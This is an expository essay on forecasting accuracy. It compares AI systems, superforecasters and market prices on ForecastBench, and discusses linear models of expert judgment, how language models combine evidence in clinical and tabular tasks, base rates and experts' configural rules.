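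A pseudonymous analyst has worked out what copying would earn. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, starts from the way ForecastBench scores market questions. It takes the squared error of a forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline. The average of these differences is the adjusted score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_i - y_i)^2 - (m_i - y_i)^2\right]$$

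Here *p* is the forecast, *m* is the market price on the deadline and *y* is the outcome. A forecaster who matched that price on every question would get exactly zero. To put the result on the 0–100 scale, ForecastBench adds back the market's average squared error over all the questions, *C*, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted score} + C}\right)$$

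Matching the deadline price would therefore score 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. But nobody could see that price when they got the questions. The older price had an average squared error 0.0076 higher, so copying it would score 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
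| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast, 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The baseline models are ordinary language models that the organisers run themselves, once with the market price in the prompt and once without it. Including the price raises their median score by more than 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by repeating the price, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average.

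Without the market price, the baseline models score only 51.5. About half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so bettors thought them nearly settled. A forecaster who got that half exactly right and gave 50% for every other question would score about 65, so the models evidently could not identify the nearly settled questions. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that ForecastBench's baseline models get no news. A market price reflects recent information as well as judgment, and a model with neither news nor a price may go wrong simply because it has no information about events since its training. The 16 points therefore can't all be attributed to missing judgment.

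Dominus also tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, by repeatedly resampling the questions to see how much each entry's score could vary by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries scored worse than the market and none scored better. The test uses the adjusted score, which sets zero at the deadline price. That price is more accurate than the one forecasters could see, so the result does not show that all 442 would have done better by copying the price they saw. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no better than they would have by copying that visible price, although some of those differences could be due to chance. The 527 entries also go back to the first rounds in 2024, so weak older models count as much as the best current ones.

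Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system come close to a clear win over the market, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom everyone would have wanted to test anyway. The argument is weaker for Cassi's system because the Institute had singled it out for its high score on the same leaderboard, and a system chosen from hundreds for its good results tends to look better than it is.

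The superforecasters also saw the market prices and used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 questions that have resolved, they had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Comparing them with the language models is fair in this respect, since both started from the same price, but the comparison measures how well each improves on a market price, not how well each would forecast without one. Starting from the price is sensible, since a forecaster who ignored it would usually do worse.

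It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a system copies market prices. In one highly ranked anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Its makers may have used the prices that ForecastBench supplied or looked up newer ones, or the system may have reached similar figures through its own research.

Index scores from different dates can't be compared to tell who has improved. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, even though their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The newer questions had been harder for the market, which raised *C* and lowered everyone's index.

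Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and according to its written rationales, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For example, they gave the September 2025 cut a 100% chance beforehand, while the market stayed in the low 90s. That example is weak evidence, because a 100% forecast gets a perfect score whenever the event happens, even if the certainty was unjustified. The newspaper also ran the test on past decisions, though with controls to keep later information out.

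### Bare models and complete systems

Much of the disagreement about how well "AI" forecasts comes from confusing bare models, where one language model answers one prompt, with systems built around such models. The entries that match superforecasters are systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number.

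Harford puts plain models, those without special tuning, at just over 61 on ForecastBench's overall scale, close to ordinary people's 62.8 and well below the best systems' 68.8. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the five best systems in a Metaculus tournament from autumn 2025 beat a plain model by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good system's lead equalled roughly nine months of progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) put plain models about six months behind in November and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

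Metaculus enters its own simple bots in the tournament, giving them a news summary and a standard prompt. One of them won in early 2025, and another came second in the next tournament. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten. The bots' models had improved, but rival developers had learned to get better forecasts from similar models.

Part of the advantage comes from combining forecasts, provided the forecasts are good. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

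De Neufville attributes the systems' success to the amount of work they can do. He argues that people often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long, while a model can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If he is right, much of the best systems' accuracy comes from collecting facts and base rates, and less of it from causal insight. The leaderboards can't show whether he is right, because they score only the final probability.

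Questions about causes and conditions may be harder for models. In the 2024 round, Karger and colleagues also asked models about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen or only one. The best model scored 0.130, worse than the 0.076 superforecasters would have scored if their separate forecasts were multiplied, ignoring any link between the events. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and found models significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought models had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters, though they had no new measurements yet.

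The best language model systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, and bare models are not far behind. The claim that language models know a great deal but predict badly was fair in 2024, but it is no longer true in general. It still holds in some narrower cases. Most ForecastBench entries have not improved on a market price they could have copied, and models that can explain hyperinflation have still extended its trend to absurd values. None of these contests scored the explanations, so a reader who sees a fluent rationale beside a forecast cannot tell from the leaderboards whether the model predicts well in that case.

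## Combining the evidence: why a formula can beat the expert it copies

Einhorn's doctors went wrong when they combined the features they had found into a single rating. Psychologists have studied this step by building linear models of individual judges. Although each model is fitted only to one person's judgments, it often predicts outcomes better than that person does.

Suppose an admissions tutor rates 200 applicants using their test scores, school grades and the strength of their references. A regression finds the three weights that best reproduce the ratings. These weights give a formula that anyone can use to rate new applicants. The formula may predict the new applicants' later marks better than the tutor does, even though it was fitted only to the tutor's ratings.

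### The lens model

The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared judgment to looking at a hidden outcome through a lens made of cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use an equation that other researchers derived from his idea in 1964. It needs two linear models with the same cues. One predicts the outcomes, here the students' marks, and the other predicts the judge's ratings. The judge's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes:

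$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- *Re* is the predictability of the outcome. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them, so no linear formula with these cues can do better.
- *Rs* is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the ratings and the model of the judge. It is 1 if the same weights account for every rating.
- *G* is the match between the judge's weights and the right ones. It is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas.
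- *C* measures valid knowledge outside the linear model. It is positive if the applicants whom the tutor rates higher than the tutor's usual weights imply also tend to get better marks than the outcome formula predicts.

If *C* is zero, a tutor with *G* = 0.90 and *Rs* = 0.75, in a subject where *Re* = 0.80, has an accuracy of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54. The model of the tutor has the same imperfect weights but applies them the same way every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The best linear formula would reach 0.80, so the tutor loses 0.18 through inconsistency and only 0.08 through imperfect weights.

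Inconsistency makes a tutor's ratings less accurate because it adds differences between applicants that are unrelated to how good they are. A tutor may mark a file down because it came late in the day or followed a brilliant one. The regression can't reproduce these variations from the cues, so it leaves them out.

It also leaves out any good reason the tutor had for departing from the usual weights. A reference might mention that an applicant's grades fell during an illness, for instance. Knowledge like this raises *C*, and the tutor draws level with the model when

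$$C = \frac{G\,R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

In the example, that requires a *C* of about 0.45. If the marks were harder to predict, with *Re* at 0.50, a *C* of about 0.20 would be enough. A more consistent tutor would also need a lower *C*. Likewise, Karelaia and Hogarth found across real studies that the model's advantage was larger when outcomes were predictable and judges were inconsistent.

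The name "consistency" is slightly misleading. A tutor who always followed a configural rule, such as ignoring the test score whenever the references were excellent, would give the same answer every time and still have an *Rs* below 1, because no fixed weights could reproduce the rule. If the rule were good, it would raise *C*.

### How real judges score on each part

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers that had measured the parts of the equation. The papers covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments, most of them from laboratory experiments.

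| Judges | *G* | *Re* | *Rs* | *C* | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of the model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Novices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | about 0.54 | about 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | about 0.48 | about 0.50 |

The approximate figures come from putting each group's averages into the equation. They are slightly off because the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages.

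On average, the model of the judge outperforms the judge by 0.09. Average *C* is far below the 0.45 that the tutor needed, so most judges' departures from their own weights were mainly noise. But this average probably somewhat understates *C* for judgments made at work. Many laboratory papers did not report *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted it as zero because of how the experiments generated their data.

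Experts do know things that the linear model misses. Their *C* of 0.17 is more than five times the novices' figure, and it almost cancels the advantage of replacing them with a model. Some of it may reflect cues that the experts could see but the researchers left out. But the experts' weights matched the right ones less well than the novices' did. Experts mostly faced harder tasks. After Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for that, the two groups' weights were about equally good, and the experts were somewhat more consistent but no more accurate overall.

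The number of cues made a larger difference. *G* averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three, while consistency hardly changed. People given more cues seem to apply their weights about as consistently, but the weights are worse. Every field study in the collection had more than three cues.

One weakness of these comparisons is that *G* × *Re* only calculates what the model would score. Karelaia and Hogarth say only a test on new cases can really establish how well the model predicts.

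### Almost any weights will do

In the best-known study of models of the judge, by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg in 1970, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to predict whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnosis, and linear models of the same clinicians averaged 0.31. The improvement is small, but the models were fitted only to the clinicians' own predictions.

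Dawes doubted that the models had extracted the clinicians' wisdom and left out the noise. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built formulas with weights of random size, using prior knowledge only to decide whether each cue should count for or against the outcome. He also tried giving every cue the same weight. His 1979 paper compares both kinds of formula with the judges in Goldberg's study and in several others, including two on graduate students.

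| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the first two rows, random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and in the third they did clearly better. The judges' own weights therefore contributed little beyond the direction of each cue. Equal weights beat the judges every time, and in both student studies they also beat weights fitted to the outcomes by regression.

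Weights matter little, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the right formula gives one cue twice the weight of another. If the cues are unrelated, a formula with equal weights still makes predictions that correlate 0.95 with those of the right one. In practice, good cues tend to go together. For example, students with high grades usually have good references. If the cues correlate 0.5, the two sets of predictions correlate 0.98. Chance in the outcome shrinks the difference further. If the right formula's predictions correlate 0.50 with the outcome, those of the equal-weights formula correlate 0.49. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, find that correlated cues and unpredictable outcomes also reduce the differences among a wider set of rules.

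Fitted weights, unlike equal weights, also pick up chance patterns in the sample. This matters less with hundreds of cases, which may be part of why fitted weights did so much better on Goldberg's 861 patients. The claim that equal weights do "nearly as well" is therefore fairer for small samples than for large ones.

Equal weights can also fail badly. If one of two unrelated cues deserves five times the weight of the other, the correlation between the equal-weight predictions and those of the right formula falls to 0.83. Getting the direction of a cue wrong is worse. If the right weights are plus two and minus one, and someone gives both cues a weight of plus one, the correlation is only 0.32. Someone, usually an expert, has to know whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction.

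Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing cues and judging what each one indicates, but bad at combining them, so people should choose the cues and a formula should add them up. This division of labour explains why formulas that weight every cue equally beat the experts in the hiring studies.

Karelaia and Hogarth's data give some support to the first half of Dawes's claim. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to work out the cues for themselves had an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who received the values from the researchers. The first group was less consistent but weighted the cues better. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, so the comparison can't prove that working out the cues helped.

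### Whether language models choose cues better than they combine them

Language models are trained on far more text about which symptoms matter in which diseases than any clinician has read. If Dawes's division applies to them, they should be good at listing the cues for an outcome but worse at using those cues to predict it.

In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities on intensive care records. They asked 15 language models to predict seven outcomes from data on a patient's first day, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. They compared the models with six standard statistical methods, including logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The table gives the AUROC for four of the outcomes in one of the two databases.

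| Outcome | Logistic regression | Best of the 15 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.908 | 0.870 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.829 | 0.741 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.523 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at predicting deaths, was not far behind. But on readmission, 13 of the 15 models ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Medical knowledge evidently helped more with predicting deaths than readmissions, which may depend less on how ill a patient is.

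The comparison favoured the formulas, because Wang and colleagues fitted them to 6,600 patients whose outcomes they knew, while the language models saw no examples in the main test. Adding some examples to the prompt helped several models, but never enough to beat the best formulas. The models are also old, but *TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer one. On a 100-point measure of how well a model picked out the patients who had the outcome, GPT-5.1 without special training scored 7 points below a specialised model on one set of patient records and 47 points below it on another.

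Wang and colleagues then tested the other half of the division with six of the language models. Three algorithms had searched the data and listed features that seemed to cause each outcome. The language models edited these lists and also wrote their own from medical knowledge. The edited lists generally gave better predictions than the originals. A Gemini model's average AUROC was almost the same with only the features on its own list (0.656) as with every feature (0.657).

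That is only weak evidence of skill at choosing cues, because Wang and colleagues gave the lists back to the language models, which had been using the full set of features poorly anyway. A better test of Dawes's division would be to give the lists to a formula.

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, did roughly that. Two language models were given each feature's name and a summary of its values, and chose which features to keep. A standard statistical method, which combines many small decision trees, then learned to predict from the chosen features. On three classification tasks, its average AUROC was 0.909 with all the features, 0.878 with those chosen by Llama-70B, which kept about 61% of them, and 0.819 with those chosen by the much smaller Qwen-7B, which kept about 30%. Ordinary statistical selection methods generally did better than Qwen even when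 they kept about as few features.

The models did use some knowledge of the subject. When Memar and colleagues replaced the feature names with meaningless labels, Qwen chose worse features for predicting quantities, though the difference was small when predicting categories. Both models are far behind today's best, so these results don't show how well a current model would choose. But they do mean we can't assume that a language model will be good at choosing the variables, which is the first half of Dawes's division.

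### What happens as the columns increase

The second half, that combining the evidence is the weak point, has stronger support. Garnelo and Czarnecki found in small tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 often stated rules that did not match its own predictions. They also gave it larger tables, each with labelled cases and some unlabelled ones to classify in a single answer, without tools. Claude did badly, and they looked for the reason.

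The researchers' first four explanations failed. Separating the two classes more clearly helped Claude less than it helped the standard methods. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer labels at a time made a difference. Claude also had no trouble reading the table. When the researchers hid the correct answers in one column among as many as 60 others, it found the column and copied it almost perfectly.

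The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns with random mixtures of the originals and varied how many there were. As the number grew, Claude's accuracy fell, while eight standard methods stayed level or improved because more mixtures preserve more of the original information. By about 16 columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common label. The same thing happened with artificial data when the researchers took two columns that held all the information and spread it over as many as 64.

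So Claude could find one useful column among 60 but could not combine 16. People also combine cues less well when there are more than three, though in Karelaia and Hogarth's data their accuracy fell much less than Claude's. The test was unusually pure because random mixtures have no meaning, so Claude's knowledge of medicine or housing could not help. It also covered mainly one model, and Garnelo works for a company that develops AI for tables and therefore has an interest in showing that general language models handle them badly.

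### Evidence that a model finds and doesn't use

In most forecasts the evidence arrives as text and in stages. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, studied this in emergency triage, where a nurse talks to a patient and assigns one of five levels of urgency. They gave six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, either the complete record or a growing part of a conversation based on it. They scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and penalised large mistakes more than small ones.

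With complete records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. With conversations, they did worse at every stage, and they reached most of their performance after the first four turns, when the patient had described the main complaint. The later turns contained medical history and vital signs but didn't reliably improve the scores. Deleting up to half of these later turns barely changed the scores, while deleting the first four changed them at every stage.

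Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, the psychological term for giving too much weight to the first piece of information. But when they moved the main complaint to the end of the conversation, the models' final scores returned to normal. The complaint apparently dominates because of its content rather than its position.

In another test, the models could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level. Three experienced clinicians did the same with 50 of the conversations. The clinicians usually waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best language model scored 0.295. Since the clinicians had only the conversations, these must have contained the information needed for a good decision.

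The models could find much of the evidence when asked. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified an average of 3.8 warning signs in the later turns of the most urgent simulated cases, compared with 1.8 in the least urgent. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value. Because the two findings come from different models, they don't quite prove that the same model identified the evidence and then misused it. A language model wrote most of the conversations, although the 50 that clinicians wrote gave similar results. Letting the models reason at length before answering helped only one of the smaller ones, and only slightly.

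Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for both steps inside the same models. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and he applied the lens model twice. The first lens covers the step from the cues in the text to the model's internal numbers, and the second covers the step from those numbers to the model's answer. To measure the first, he trained probes, which are simple linear formulas that predict the author from the internal numbers alone.

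The probes distinguished human from AI texts well in six open-weight models and their further-trained versions, whereas the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong direction. A linear formula thus beat the model whose internal numbers it used. Training on correct answers gave the formula an advantage, but it could not have succeeded if those numbers had lacked the information.

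A model can combine the cues well and still give wrong answers if its threshold is in the wrong place. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled few of the AI-written chat messages as AI, including those it had written itself. Yet its confidence ratings ranked the messages well above chance, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. Claude labelled nearly everything human because its threshold for "AI" was too high, and lowering that threshold would fix the mistake.

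### Why copying a language model may help less

Replacing a judge with a formula that models the judge works mainly by removing inconsistency. Language models may have less inconsistency to remove, since *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that they are often more consistent than people when they label data. A judge who makes the same mistake every time has a high *Rs*, and a formula copied from that judge repeats the mistake.

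Some recent results suggest that much of the error in language models is of this kind. The six triage models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers, so a vote among them did not help. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked models to guess the weights for regressions. Errors from repeated attempts correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, and rewording the request or switching to another company's model changed little. Averaging several people's answers usually cancels some of their errors, but it can't cancel errors they all share.

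Researchers have built something close to a model of the judge in which the judge is a language model. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked language models to compare pairs of things on a numerical property, such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately asked for the numbers themselves. A logistic regression then predicted each choice from three superficial cues, including which item the question named first. For the smallest models, the regression predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did, because the choices often contradicted those numbers. For larger models, the numbers were the better predictor, so at least on this simple task, the mismatch between models' numbers and their choices shrinks as models improve.

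Claude's behaviour on large tables was harder to copy. Garnelo and Czarnecki tried 252 versions of standard statistical methods, and the best matched only 64.8% of Claude's predictions. Adding random guesses that became more frequent with more columns raised the match by less than one percentage point, so Claude doesn't seem to have been applying a familiar rule carelessly. They measured only how well the copies agreed with Claude, so a poor copy might still have predicted better than Claude did.

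### When the formula has little to learn from

Language models can outperform a fitted formula. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes Cedar, a system in which a language model cites evidence from a patient's records and checks its own work. Cedar predicted complications and other outcomes for young people two years into their care. For 2,489 patients with type 2 diabetes, its AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.656 to 0.700 for the trained statistical methods. For 4,018 patients with type 1 diabetes, Cedar scored 0.756 and the statistical methods scored 0.603 to 0.631.

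Many of the outcomes were uncommon, so even a few thousand patients gave the formulas few examples to learn from. Compared with the formulas, Cedar did best on outcomes that doctors rarely screen for. General medical knowledge helps most when examples are scarce, because it can make up for the missing ones. Cedar is also a complete system with several steps, whereas the intensive-care study tested models on their own, so some of Cedar's advantage may come from how its designers made it search and check.

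*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures this trade-off by counting how many cases a formula must be trained on before its error falls to the language model's level. If that takes 50 cases, the model's knowledge is worth 50 cases for that question. A hospital with 6,600 past patients would then do better with the formula, and a clinic with 30 would do better with the model.

A language model and a formula can also work together. In *AutoElicit* (2024), a language model guesses the weight of each cue and how uncertain that guess is, and a linear model starts from those guesses and adjusts them to fit the available data. This resembles Dawes's division of labor, except that the language model supplies rough weights as well as directions. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* found that such guesses improved predictions on several problems. Without the names of the cues, though,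 Claude Opus 4.7 gave only neutral guesses of around zero for every weight. When the researchers created problems with random true weights, guesses based on the names made predictions worse with 20 cases to learn from. The guesses therefore help only where what the language model has learned about the subject is right.

A simpler solution is to let the language model run code. Claude failed on wide tables because it had to produce the labels directly. With a few lines of Python, it could have fitted a logistic regression, and the number of columns would have mattered much less. *CT Open* (2026) suggests a similar approach to forecasting clinical trials, in which language models train conventional predictors themselves. The model must still decide what to calculate, though. *SleuthBench* (2026) gave six models Python and tables of 1,000 rows with a pattern hidden in them, and finding the pattern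 was still difficult.

Fitting a formula also requires past cases with known outcomes, which are scarce for a question like whether two governments will sign a treaty by June. *LEAP* (2026) divides the work the same way but doesn't need such cases. The language model judges how well each piece of evidence fits each possible outcome without seeing the other evidence or any running total, so an early report can't affect how it judges a later one. A probability formula then combines the judgments.

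The drawback of this separation is that the model counts the same evidence twice when two pieces of evidence come from one source. Suppose the treaty initially has a 20% chance of being signed, and two newspapers each carry a report that is twice as likely to appear if the governments are going to sign than if they are not. A formula that treats the reports as independent raises the chance to 50%. If both newspapers relied on the same official, the right figure is 33%.

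## From causes to a probability: what a causal story leaves out

The treaty calculation needed a starting chance, which was 20%, and an estimate of how much more likely each report would be if the governments were going to sign than if they were not. A causal story usually contains neither number. An analyst can correctly explain why two governments want a treaty and still have no good reason to say 25% rather than 70%.

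Suppose an analyst has to forecast whether a government will default on its debt within a year. The analyst knows that the government's foreign-currency reserves are falling and that this makes default more likely, but not by how much. The risk might rise by a tenth or tenfold. An emergency loan may also be on its way, which would lower the risk, and the analyst may not know which effect is larger. The causal story also leaves out how often governments in similar trouble default, because it covers only this one. Some forecasting systems now draw graphs of causes before they give a probability, but these graphs lack the same information until someone adds numbers to the arrows.

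### What a missing base rate costs

Suppose 4% of comparable governments default in a given year. Suppose also that the warning signs in this case are three times as common before a default as in other years. The two figures combine most easily as odds. A chance of 4% means odds of 4 to 96, and the evidence triples them:

$$\frac{4}{96} \times 3 = \frac{12}{96} = \frac{1}{8}$$

Odds of 1 to 8 are a probability of one in nine, or about 11%. A forecaster who finds the story compelling might easily say 60%. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the Brier score to expect is

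$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster, because it comes from chance in the outcome. The second is the error added by giving the wrong probability.

| Forecast | Cost of missing the right figure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (base rate and evidence) | 0 | 0.099 |
| 4% (base rate only) | 0.005 | 0.104 |
| 50% (no information) | 0.151 | 0.250 |
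| 60% (compelling story) | 0.239 | 0.338 |

In this example, using the evidence correctly improves the score by only 0.005 over the base rate, while overreacting to it worsens the score by almost 50 times as much. The forecaster who says 60% knows more about the country than one who always says 4%, but scores far worse. A forecast of 60% would be justified only if the warning signs were 36 times as common before a default, rather than three times. In that case, ignoring them would be the serious mistake, so the example doesn't show that forecasters should always keep to the base rate.

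A forecaster who knows only some of the causes at work in a case still needs a number for the rest, and the base rate is usually the best one available. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to this way of reasoning in the 1940s. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because that person will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes at work in their life could predict which. Allport was right about someone who knew all the causes, but his objection does not remove the need for a base rate when some of them are unknown.

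### Why experts like configural rules

Experts often handle opposing causes with configural rules, in which one piece of evidence changes the meaning of another. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers who did this. Each rated how likely the share prices of 128 invented companies were to rise substantially within a year. The companies differed in 11 features, such as dividend yield and earnings trend, which one broker had chosen as the fewest he could comfortably work with.

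That broker treated rising earnings as a good sign if the share's recent low points were falling, and as a bad sign if they were rising. When Slovic asked why, he had an explanation for each combination. If earnings were rising but the price was falling, the whole market might be weak and it might be a good time to buy. If both were rising, the share might already be overpriced. If the price was rising while earnings fell, perhaps "the smart money knows the earnings will be up next year".

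Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they allow rising earnings to support either forecast. The two brokers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.32, although the first had recruited the second because he thought they chose shares in a similar way. Slovic could not check who was right, since the companies did not exist.

Camerer and Johnson thought that rules like these probably explained much of experts' poor record. According to Hambrick's summary, the rules are appealing partly because they are easy to apply. A tutor who accepts applicants with a grade average above 3.0 and a test score above 1200 never has to decide how far a high test score should make up for low grades. But the tutor will then accept an applicant with 3.1 and 1210 and reject one with 2.9 and 1500.

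Configural rules also make better stories than weighted sums. Camerer and Johnson give the example of a woman who hallucinated a raven beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist concluded that she imagined dying or leaving her husband, like Lenore in the poem. There is no obvious weight for a formula to give a raven or knowledge of Poe, but the combination readily suggests a story.

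There are also many combinations to choose from. Six cues form 15 pairs, so an expert can nearly always find one that accounts for a surprising case, which is why such rules fit past cases and fail on new ones. Suppose that none of the 15 pairs is really connected with the outcome, and that an expert accepts any pattern that chance would produce only one time in 20. If the pairs are independent, there is a 54% chance that the expert will accept at least one. With 11 cues, as the brokers had, there are 55 pairs and the chance is 94%. Each combination also covers few cases. If each cue divides the cases in half, a rule about two cues rests on a quarter of them, so an expert who remembers 40 cases is generalising from about 10.

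### Why the rules survive feedback

People often fail to learn from experience that a rule is bad because they don't see the cases that would show it. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. Suppose 60% of all applicants would do well, and a manager's hiring rule is no better than picking at random. About 60% of the hires will still succeed, so the rule will seem to work more often than not. The manager never learns that about 60% of the rejected applicants would have succeeded too.

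When an expert does learn of a failure, they can save a configural rule by adding a condition. For example, they might conclude that good grades and a confident interview predict success except in people who have changed jobs twice. The new rule fits every past case, including the failure, but it is based on even fewer of them.

People can learn configural rules when the feedback is prompt and complete. *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, by Edgell, Harbison and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 181 students diagnosed 400 invented patients with one of two strains of flu and saw the right answer after each. In one version, a third symptom determined which of two others was informative. The students learned this rule but relied on it too little. The right weight was 0.20 for each informative symptom and for each combination, but on average the students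 gave the symptoms 0.16 and the combinations 0.11. People therefore don't seem to overuse complicated patterns in general. Experts may do so because their theories suggest patterns that feedback rarely corrects.

How much harm the rules do is less clear. In *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, Ganzach (1997) reanalysed the judgments of the 29 clinicians in Goldberg's study (13 staff psychologists and 16 trainees). Most of them gave extra weight to whichever test scores looked most pathological, so they judged a patient with one very high score and one low score to be more ill than a patient with two moderate scores. The staff psychologists did this more than the trainees, which Ganzach attributes to training that focuses on illness. The hospital diagnoses showed no reliable sign of the same pattern, although a weak one could easily have gone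 undetected.

Yet the two groups were equally accurate, with correlations of 0.285 for the staff and 0.281 for the trainees. The extra weight explained only about 1% of the variation in a typical clinician's judgments, so it could have had little effect on accuracy. Replacing the clinicians with linear models, which removes both configural rules and inconsistency, had raised accuracy by only 0.03. The best formula was 0.15 more accurate than those models, and that difference came from the weights the clinicians gave to the individual scores. In this study, at least, configural rules can't be the main reason experts predicted badly.

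Formulas don't gain much from configural rules either. In the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl discuss, formulas with such rules did better than those without, but almost all of the difference came from one very large study. Without that study, the formulas with configural rules were correct about two percentage points more often.

### Broken legs

Sometimes one fact should override everything else. Meehl's 1954 book gives the standard example. An equation predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible person would disregard the equation, which has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in its data had one.

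Unlike the raven, the broken leg has an effect whose size is obvious. Lowering the probability that the professor goes out from 90% to 5% requires evidence that is 171 times as likely if the professor stays at home as if the professor goes out. A newly broken leg may well meet that standard. Causal knowledge gives an accurate forecast here because one cause clearly outweighs all the others.

Most apparent exceptions are weaker, and acting on them is risky. Suppose a formula gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert reverses 20 of them. If the expert chose those 20 at random, the formula would on average have been right in 14 cases and wrong in 6, so the reversals would reduce the total from 70 to 62. The expert breaks even only if the formula was wrong in half of the chosen cases, compared with 30% of cases overall.

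Experts do find some real exceptions, since the lens model studies showed that their departures from their usual weights contain some valid information. But if real exceptions were common and easy to recognise, clinicians should often be more accurate than formulas, especially when they have more information. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies, the clinicians had everything the formula used and more, yet they were seldom more accurate. The 8 studies in which they clearly were had no subject or type of clinician in common, which is roughly what we would expect from chance.

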